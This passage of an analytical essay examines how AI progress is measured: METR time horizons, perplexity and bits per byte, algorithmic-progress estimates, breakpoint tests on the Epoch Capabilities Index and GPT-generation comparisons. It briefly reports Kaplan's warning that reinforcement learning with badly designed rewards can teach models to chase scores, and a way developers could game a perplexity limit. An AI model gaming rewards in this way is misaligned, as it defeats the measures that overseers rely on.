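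If such an error made the three early horizons half as long as they should be, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time in the 12-model calculation from 208 days to 235. If it made them twice as long as they should be, correcting it would shorten the doubling time to 186 days. Neither correction would overturn METR's finding of rapid exponential growth. But METR's interval of 166 to 240 days comes from resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it doesn't account for an error in how METR timed one whole set of tasks.

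An error common to all the SWAA tasks would largely cancel when measuring progress within the early period, but that leaves only three models to compare. The published horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 imply a doubling every 287 days between February 2019 and March 2022. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the true doubling time could be anywhere from about 210 to 450 days.

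## Using text prediction error to reach further back

METR's horizons cover only three models from before 2023, and two of those are stand-ins. Far more early results exist for a simpler test: how well a model predicts ordinary text. Developers train language models to do this, so papers that introduced a model usually reported the result. The test needs no worked examples and no method for extracting an answer from the model's output. It also works on models too weak to answer any question, and weak models don't all score alike at the level of random guessing.

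The usual test texts were Penn Treebank, which consists of newspaper articles, and WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A model splits text into tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

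Here n is the number of tokens in the test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Loss and perplexity are averages per token, which causes trouble when two models split text differently. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes (an English letter or a space takes one byte):

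bits per byte = n × L / (number of bytes × ln 2)

For example, the word "unbelievable" has 12 bytes. One model might split it into "un" and "believable" and give each piece a probability of 1/16. Another model with a smaller vocabulary might split it into "un", "bel", "iev" and "able" and give each piece a probability of 1/4. Both models would give the whole word a probability of 1/256.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
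|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger vocabulary | 2 | 2.77 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 4 | 1.39 | 4 | 0.67 |

The second model's perplexity is four times lower, although the two predict the word equally well.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 split text in the same way, so their perplexities are comparable. On Penn Treebank, Brown and colleagues reported 20.5 for GPT-3 against 35.8 for GPT-2, a fall in loss of 0.56. They dropped the Wikipedia tests because of contamination but kept Penn Treebank because its text is older than the modern internet.

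### How much less compute the same loss required

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used old perplexity results to estimate how quickly developers learned to reach a given loss with less computation. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, which were available for around 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023.

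They started from a scaling law that DeepMind had published with its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ho and colleagues then let the other two terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

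Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year, so a and b are the rates at which newer methods reduce the loss for a given model size and amount of text. Of about 90 versions, the preferred one gives each test its own A and B and sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate E.

Under this equation, the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss halves every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the amount of text needed halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years. The estimates were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, which give 11.8 years for parameters and 9.2 months for text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the two halving rates can be added, and the compute needed halves about every 8.7 months. The study's main estimate, a median over resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The split between parameters and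 text is too uncertain to interpret, since neither a nor b is distinguishable from zero on its own.

Over the 46 months from February 2019 to December 2022, the compute needed for a given loss would have fallen about 45-fold by the central estimate, but only 9-fold at the slow end of the interval and about 1,200-fold at the fast end. Ho and colleagues also did a cruder check, in which they looked for later models that matched an older one's perplexity and compared the compute. This gave a similar spread, with a halving time of 5.9 months at GPT-2's perplexity and 14.9 months at that of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019.

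They also looked for a one-time change in the rate, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the dividing line. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, but they warn that their method could easily have missed smaller ones.

Ho and colleagues attribute about 93% of the predicted fall in perplexity between an early transformer in 2018 and GPT-3 to larger models and more text. (The transformer is the type of network behind all the GPT models.) They attribute only 7% to better methods, which use both more efficiently.

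Vocabulary differences seem to be a minor problem when comparing perplexities from 200 papers, because researchers using the same test mostly used similar vocabularies, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank and 268,000 for the larger version of WikiText. When Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, they estimated a halving time of 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1).

Context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use, is a bigger worry. Models predict an article's text better when they can use more of what came before, and context lengths grew over the years. The main analysis doesn't correct for this. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly gain from longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the gain from better algorithms. They suggest that much of the gain from longer contexts is itself algorithmic progress. That is fair if newer methods made the longer contexts possible,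 but less so if testers merely gave later models more text.

Researchers also prepared the test text in different ways, and papers often left out the details. Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard tests and argue that the remaining differences are too small to matter compared with a year of algorithmic progress, which lowers perplexity by around 10%. This is a reasonable defence of a trend fitted to 231 models, but it is not much help for comparing two of them.

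Later work casts doubt on a single steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer methods with the LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer replaced. Together, all the innovations tested cut the compute needed to match the loss of a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations by a factor of only about 8. When the results are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch to the transformer alone cuts compute by a factor of 352. That switch accounts for 72% of the gains at the larger scale, measured in logarithms, and most of the rest comes from training smaller models on more text, as Chinchilla did.

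If so, an 8.4-month halving time describes the early period poorly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both transformers, so the big compute saving from that architecture came before GPT-2. The other big saving, from Chinchilla, came near the end of the period, in March 2022.

Estimates based on benchmark scores show faster progress. Epoch AI compares its capability trend with the compute used to train each model and attributes whatever compute doesn't explain to better software. Using this approach in 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate from text prediction error, because benchmark scores also reflect training done after the text-prediction stage, and the benchmark data are mostly from 2023 onwards.

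### From loss to useful ability

The value of loss as a measure depends on how closely it tracks useful abilities, since few people want a model only to predict newspaper articles. Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* examined this by plotting the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss. Averaged over groups of tests, scores rose fairly smoothly as loss fell, and the full-size GPT-3 scored about as well as one would expect from the smaller versions.

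Scores on individual tests can depart widely from this pattern. In the GPT-3 paper, the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80%. The full model used about 13 times as much training compute, which would lower its loss by only about 12% under a 2020 scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.048. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the full model did no better than guessing.

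Loss is an average over every token in a text, and very few of those tokens are answers to arithmetic problems. A model can therefore go from very bad to good at arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss.

Training after the text-prediction stage widens the gap. Instruction training and reasoning training, which rewards a model for working its way to correct answers, are not designed to improve predictions of ordinary text, and published losses are normally those of the base model.

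### The 2026 proposal to limit AI by perplexity

This gap became a policy question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to help set limits on AI development. Under the proposal, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

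Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a private sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5's loss is about 0.99 and GPT-4's is about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. These losses are much lower than those on Penn Treebank mainly because code is more predictable than newspaper prose.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing from the series. Pachocki explains that their predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on, but he thinks testing them alongside modern models on general text would be informative.

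Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The early decline was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly one year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three years at the slower rate. It then fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3 in 2025.

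Part of that plateau may come from a change in vocabulary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI switched to a new vocabulary with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens contained 5% more code on average, a model that predicted code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's vocabulary and test text for MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte to compare models from companies with different vocabularies.

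Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

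Kaplan's strongest evidence pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models, o1 and o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show smaller differences, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability, but no maximum.

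Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. He thinks a limit on loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the two disagree less about the facts than about how heavily a limit should rely on this one number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit despite its flaws, but show how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. Developers in 2019 had no reason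 to make their models look worse, so this kind of cheating doesn't threaten the early record.

### Which questions about early models loss can answer

Kaplan's objection is also weaker for the early years. GPT-2, the original GPT-3 and Gopher were all base models, so they had no later training that their loss would fail to reflect. If two of them were tested on the same text, bits per byte is good evidence of which predicted text better and reasonable evidence of which was more capable overall. This comparison becomes less reliable from 2022, because InstructGPT and its successors could do things for users that their base models' loss doesn't reflect.

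Loss can also show how quickly text prediction improved over several years, and roughly how much of that improvement came from larger training runs. The perplexity record is the only one in this history that covers hundreds of models and begins well before GPT-2. But it is too noisy to measure the rate of improvement in a single year, and it doesn't measure how quickly models got better at useful work.

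The published losses are of little use for comparing one generational step with another. GPT-3's loss was 0.56 lower than GPT-2's on newspaper text, and GPT-4's was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's on code. Because the texts differ, these figures don't show which step was larger. Even on a single text, the size of a step depends on the lowest possible loss, E, which is unknown. On OpenAI's code, GPT-4 removed 12% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss if E is 0.3, and 28% if E is 0.7.

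A single series from GPT-2 to the present would require every base model's bits per byte on the same general text, preferably text none of them had seen in training. OpenAI would have to supply the figure for the original GPT-3.

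## Testing whether progress changed pace

Cotra and Denain found a bend in OpenAI's losses by fitting two straight lines to them. Other researchers have looked for a bend in benchmark scores in much the same way, mostly using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Two lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one, so researchers need to test whether the second line improves the fit more than noise alone would.

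### One line or two

An analyst keeps only the frontier models and gives them two fits, a single straight line and a pair of lines that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

Here t is the release date and t* is the breakpoint, both in years. Before the breakpoint the last term is zero, so scores rise by b points a year, and afterwards they rise by b + c points a year. A program tries thousands of dates for t* and keeps the one with the smallest RSS, the sum of the squared gaps between the fitted lines and the actual scores.

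The pair of lines has an unfair advantage because it has more numbers to adjust. Two common measures make up for this with a penalty:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

n is the number of points and k is how many numbers the fit has to estimate, which is 2 for the single line and 4 for the pair. Lower values are better. BIC has the heavier penalty whenever there are eight points or more.

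### The December 2025 test

Epoch AI ran this test on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, using the extended version of its index. Only 17 were frontier models. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained a year | 10.9 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| RSS | 237 | 138 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

(The single line's slope and the RSS values come from repeating the fit on the published scores, which reproduces the other figures.)

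Two lines fit the data better than one, even after the penalty for their extra parameters. The odds in favour of two lines are 13.5 to 1 by AIC and 5.7 to 1 by BIC. If one line and two were equally likely beforehand, the BIC odds imply a probability of about 85% that the trend bends.

That is decent evidence but far from conclusive, and AIC overstates the odds for such a small sample. The usual small-sample correction lowers them from 13.5 to about 2. Both measures also count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although searching over 5,000 possible dates gives more chances to fit noise than fitting one would.

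As a check, Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples of 17 from the frontier points, allowing repeats. Two lines beat one in 90% of the samples by AIC and in about 80% by BIC. A similar exercise, which found the frontier afresh each time, gave these 90% intervals:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 6 | 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 13 | 18 |
| Speedup | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
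| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The two ranges of slopes don't overlap, which is the best evidence here that something changed. But a speedup of 1.3 is very different from one of 3.1, and the change could have happened at any time in a 17-month period that begins three days after GPT-4 came out.

The date of the break helps in judging what caused the speedup. Epoch AI says the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and slightly after the end of its interval. Reasoning models could still be the cause. Two joined lines cannot represent a sudden jump, so if reasoning models caused one, the fit would spread it over the surrounding months and could easily put the bend too early.

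### Six points before the break

Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the breakpoint, and four of those (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) came out within 97 days, between December 2021 and March 2022. The next frontier model, GPT-4, came a year later. Almost another year passed before Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 by 0.8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months.

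The earlier slope therefore depends on which of these six points the fit includes. The table below shows how the December 2025 result changes when the series starts later, with the breakpoint held at 8 April 2024.

| First model in the series | Points before the break | Earlier slope | Later slope | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
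| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 3 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |

Progress is faster after the break in every row, and the slope after the break is nearly the same throughout. The slope before the break varies by a factor of four, so the speedup varies too. Two of the three alternatives give speedups outside the published interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

The frontier rule can misclassify models released near the start of a dataset. If the data start in January 2023, LLaMA-65B counts as a frontier model because the table contains nothing better from before its release, even though GPT-3.5 had scored almost ten points higher a year earlier. Somebody has to notice this and remove LLaMA-65B by hand, and that decision changes the estimated speedup from 1.5 to 6.1.

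The early scores are uncertain, and resampling the models apparently doesn't account for this. If the four models from 2021 and early 2022 were all 10 points weaker than estimated, and later scores stayed the same, progress would have gone from 12.8 points a year to 15.0, a speedup by a factor of only 1.2. If they were all 3 points stronger, the factor would be 2.2. Both changes fall within the four models' intervals, though in some cases only just.

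Keeping only record scores also introduces bias. A model is more likely to set a record if error raises its score, and the errors were largest in the early years. Megatron-Turing NLG is on the frontier because it beat GLaM by one point, but its interval is 33 points wide. If such errors raised the early frontier, the estimated early slope is too low and the estimated speedup is too large.

### A speedup or the end of a pause

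The earlier slope of 8.3 points a year also describes the period before the break poorly, because it averages a period of fast progress with a period of almost none. A line through the five data points from Gopher to GPT-4 rises by 14.6 points a year. From GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, the frontier rose by less than one point in almost a year.

Taken at face value, the scores fit another account about equally well, in which progress was fast up to GPT-4, paused for a year and then resumed at about the old pace. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a similar pattern in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It says the chart looks like stagnation after GPT-4, followed by rapid improvement from reinforcement learning and, after o3, a return to the earlier slope.

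The figure of 14.6 is not reliable enough to establish this. It comes from five scores, four of them with wide intervals, and depends heavily on Gopher's low score. But the test could not have found a pause, because a single breakpoint can't represent one. Choosing between the two accounts would require reliable scores from 2020 to 2022.

GPT-4 has an even larger influence in Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which left out everything before 2023. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 frontier reasoning models and another to 10 models without reasoning, the earliest of which was GPT-4. The first line rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. Removing GPT-4 raises the second rate to 10.8, which would reduce the ratio between the two rates from 2.2 to about 1.3.

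GPT-4 was certainly a frontier model, so there is no good reason to drop it. But starting a trend with an exceptional model makes later progress look slow. Judging whether GPT-4 was exceptional requires data from the years before it, and the update contains none.

### How the start date changes the rate

Ho and colleagues found a rate of 0.55 units a year on the scale behind the ECI, using data from 2023 onwards. When they added the 100 or so earlier scores, the rate fell by almost a quarter, to 0.42 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46).

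The difference between the two trends is large enough to matter for forecasting. Continuing the faster trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4 units, and the slower one gives about 3.8, a gap of more than a year's progress at either rate.

A speedup would produce this pattern, since a longer series includes more of the slow years. Early scores that are too high would also produce it. The drop from 0.55 to 0.42 therefore isn't separate evidence that progress accelerated.

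Ho and colleagues also looked for a break in both versions of the data. In the version that starts in 2023, they found one in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. With the earlier models included, the rate rose about 1.7-fold in mid-2024. These results agree well with the December 2025 analysis, but the two analyses share most of their scores, so the agreement is mainly a check on the calculations.

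The choice of breakpoint can matter as much as the choice of start date. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it applied a two-line fit to its own version of the ECI. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three previous models on its frontier, and got speedups from 1.86 to 4.3. It also re-estimated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. This check would be useful to others who use the test.

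The estimated change in pace also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In a report published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The early record probably omits some unreleased models too, since The Indian Express mentions that METR also identified one from Anthropic dating to 2022.

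### How often the test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues simulated data to measure how often the test is wrong, because with real data nobody knows whether progress actually sped up. They created imaginary models whose ability rose at a steady rate and then, in some versions, two, four or eight times as fast. They gave the models scores on imaginary benchmarks, estimated their abilities from the scores alone and fitted two lines to the frontier. They counted a speedup as detected if the ratio of the slopes was above a set threshold.

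With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two or three months if all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speedup made surprisingly little difference.

The test also often detected a speedup when there wasn't one. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of time the data covered. Ho and colleagues conclude that the test is useful for flagging a possible speedup but needs support from other evidence.

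A little arithmetic shows how weak an alarm is on its own. Even if the test never missed a real speedup, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. Someone who thought a speedup had a 50% chance beforehand should then put it at about 72%. (The real data didn't quite raise an alarm by this standard, as 1.95 is just under the threshold of 2.)

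These error rates don't apply directly to the December 2025 analysis, which used AIC and BIC instead of a threshold. The simulations are still a reason for caution when two lines are fitted to a short series and the later one is steeper.

For claims about early progress, the simulations are much too optimistic. This table sets the example settings beside the real record.

| | Example simulation | Real record before 2023 |
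|---|---|---|
| Models | 60 a year for ten years | 9 in the extended ECI, all from a five-month period |
| Scores | About 450 a year, before removing extreme ones | About 100 in all |
| Benchmarks for each model | 7 or 8 on average | As few as 3 |
| Typical scatter in ability | 0.05 units, or about 1 ECI point | Intervals 18 to 109 ECI points wide |

The last row compares real variation in ability (the simulated scatter) with errors in measuring ability (the intervals). Both make a bend in the trend harder to see, and the measurement errors are far larger. Ho and colleagues also tried other settings, but the lowest was 40 models a year, which would supply 160 models over four years.

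The simulated speedup also began in 2027, after seven years of steady, well-measured progress. The test could detect it within a few months because the earlier slope was already known. In the real data, nearly all the good measurements are from 2023 onwards, and new data from 2026 won't make the 2021 slope any clearer.

### Eight curves and four measures

Progress might also have sped up gradually, with no breakpoint at all. The December 2025 analysis didn't test for this, but Epoch AI did in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, its report of April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve:

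- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line with one break, if BIC justified it
- a line with a slight, logarithmic acceleration
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date

It applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, its own mathematics index, and an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

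The report judged each curve by its predictions instead of penalising complicated curves. The program fitted a curve to the data up to some date and measured its error on the models from the following six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated both steps. A curve that bends to follow noise tends to predict badly, so its flexibility gives it no advantage. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

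Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a value for every day, so that several releases in quick succession wouldn't count for more than one release after a long gap. Using daily values addresses a weakness of the December analysis, where four models released within 97 days supplied two-thirds of the points before the break. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions each time.

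The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The September 2026 update shows the same jump. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3, nearly five points above the line for other models, which was at about 132.6.

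The WeirdML index showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. In that case, the speedup would be real but limited to certain skills. The second is that the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change, and WeirdML may have sped up too.

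The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI accepts that other skills may not have improved as much. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker support than it looks, because training aimed at programming and mathematics would raise all of them together.

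Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate because, on each measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the best one. When it tested the ranking by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the period for the daily data, a different curve often came out ahead. The competing curves all show faster progress in 2025 than in 2023, but their forecasts differ. Two straight lines imply a new steady pace, while an exponential curve implies that the pace keeps rising.

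It is also hard to say what caused the change. Developers began using more computation to answer each question, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within a few months of each other, so researchers can't separate their effects by timing alone.

### Whether the early data matter

Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023. This is right for the claim that the ECI frontier has risen faster since 2024 than it did between GPT-4 and the spring of 2024. That comparison needs no early models, and the result is the same for every start date in the table above and with the different method used in the April 2026 report.

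Ho and colleagues add that early models are less representative for forecasting, which is also mostly right. A forecast for next year depends on the recent slope, which stays between 15.5 and 16.2 points a year wherever the series begins, so knowing how fast models improved in 2020 would hardly change the forecast.

The argument is weaker for forecasts further ahead. Estimating how likely the pace is to change again requires knowing how often it has changed before, and a record that starts in 2023 contains at most one or two changes.

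The size of any speedup is hard to estimate because it is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so an error in the earlier slope changes the result. If the later slope is about 16, an earlier slope of 11 gives a speedup of about 1.5, and an earlier slope of 4 gives a speedup of about 4. The data from before 2023 are too poor to choose between these, and leaving those data out makes the estimate depend on GPT-4 instead.

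This worry does not undermine the finding of a recent speedup, but it is a reason not to say that the pace "nearly doubled" without giving the interval. It is a stronger reason not to compare the present with the early period as a whole. None of these tests includes GPT-2 or the original GPT-3, and the few scores from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with progress either much slower than today's or about as fast. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, but they include too few early models to date or measure any change of pace in those years.

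## Comparing GPT-3 to GPT-4 with GPT-4 to GPT-5

Sparse early data also complicate the more popular question of whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger step forward. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people thought it was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, judged it an incremental step on benchmarks and not very exciting for experts. Others thought progress had been faster than ever. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the jump from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

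The main measures disagree about which step was larger.

| Measure | Model standing for GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale behind the ECI, with pre-2023 data | text-davinci-001 | 0.61 units | 0.99 units |
| Extended ECI | InstructGPT | 21 points | 24 points |
| Time horizon, first version | davinci-002 | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | davinci-002 (old estimate) | 23-fold | 61-fold |

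OpenAI's published losses can't add a row, because they begin with GPT-3.5.

### How firm each answer is

The first row comes from Ho and colleagues' fit that includes early models. It places text-davinci-001 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the steps to be equal, GPT-3 would have to be 0.38 units weaker than estimated, a difference equal to about 11 months of progress at the rate found in the same fit.

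On the extended index, Epoch AI scores InstructGPT at 104.6 and GPT-4 at 125.8, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so the earlier step is 21.2 points and the later one is 24.2. A much smaller error would make the steps equal on this index, since InstructGPT would only have to be 3 points weaker, which is well within its interval. With GPT-4 held at its central score, that interval allows the earlier step to be anywhere from 14 to 46 points.

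GPT-4's score matters even more, because it ends one step and starts the other. Raising it by 1.5 points would lengthen the first step and shorten the second enough to make them equal. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is still fairly well measured. It is 24 points in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, and could range from 20 to 29 given GPT-4's interval.

The comparison using time horizons depends just as much on the estimate for GPT-4. In METR's first version, the horizons were about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The two factors would be equal if GPT-4's horizon were 4.5 minutes. METR's revised estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, which is enough to make the second factor larger, and its revised estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 widens the gap.

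The revised factor of 23, though, divides GPT-4's horizon on the new set of tasks by GPT-3's horizon on the old set. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would again be the larger one only if GPT-3's horizon were under 3.4 seconds, slightly below its published interval, which starts at about 4 seconds.

Neither version shows reliably which step was larger. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two steps is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5, because GPT-4's horizon counts twice. The ratio is only 1.4 in the first version and 2.6 in the opposite direction in the second. In his note for METR, Kwa complains that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, which is easy to do in this comparison.

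Old and revised figures are also easy to mix by accident. The FAQ on METR's main page still gives GPT-5's old horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Dividing that by GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes gives a factor of 39, which matches neither version. The revised figures in the table predate METR's March 2026 correction, but even if that correction cut GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would still be about 49-fold.

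### Comparing scores on individual benchmarks

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete from shortly after GPT-5's release, traces part of the common impression that progress had slowed to a *New Scientist* report that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's had been. When asked which benchmarks he meant, the reporter named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

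Saturation made the earlier gains of 42 and 67 points impossible to match, since only 14 points remained on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

Placing the MMLU scores on an S-shaped curve removes some of this unfairness, but the later step still looks smaller. After a correction for guessing, the rise from GPT-3's 44% to GPT-4's 86% is 2.6 units on a curve with a slope of 1. Another step of that size would have required a score of 98.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 93%, a step of only 0.8 units. This is evidence for the common impression, though not strong evidence, because the step sizes depend heavily on the shape of the curve near the top. If faulty questions capped the possible score at 94%, for example, the step from GPT-4 to o3 would be 2.2 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would be 3.0.

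Harder tests favour the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 just as unfairly. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-3 could not have scored below zero, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could be at most 2.8 points on that test, however much better GPT-4 was. Obsolete also cites a composite of leading benchmarks on which GPT-4 scores 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 69. The earlier step could be at most 25 points on that composite, and the later one is 44.

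Epoch AI tried to make the comparison fairer by using different benchmarks for each step. It looked for tests that AI researchers cited widely at the time and that the older model struggled with. It found dramatic improvements both times and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were major advances.

Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence against calling GPT-5 a minor update, but it can't show which of the two steps was larger. Choosing tests on which the older model did badly leaves room for a large gain at each step. Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice of tests was subjective and that percentage points are an imperfect measure.

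Epoch AI also had no scores for the March 2023 release of GPT-4 on three tests, so it used the earliest version it could find scores for. This was the June 2023 update for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for a mock olympiad qualifier.

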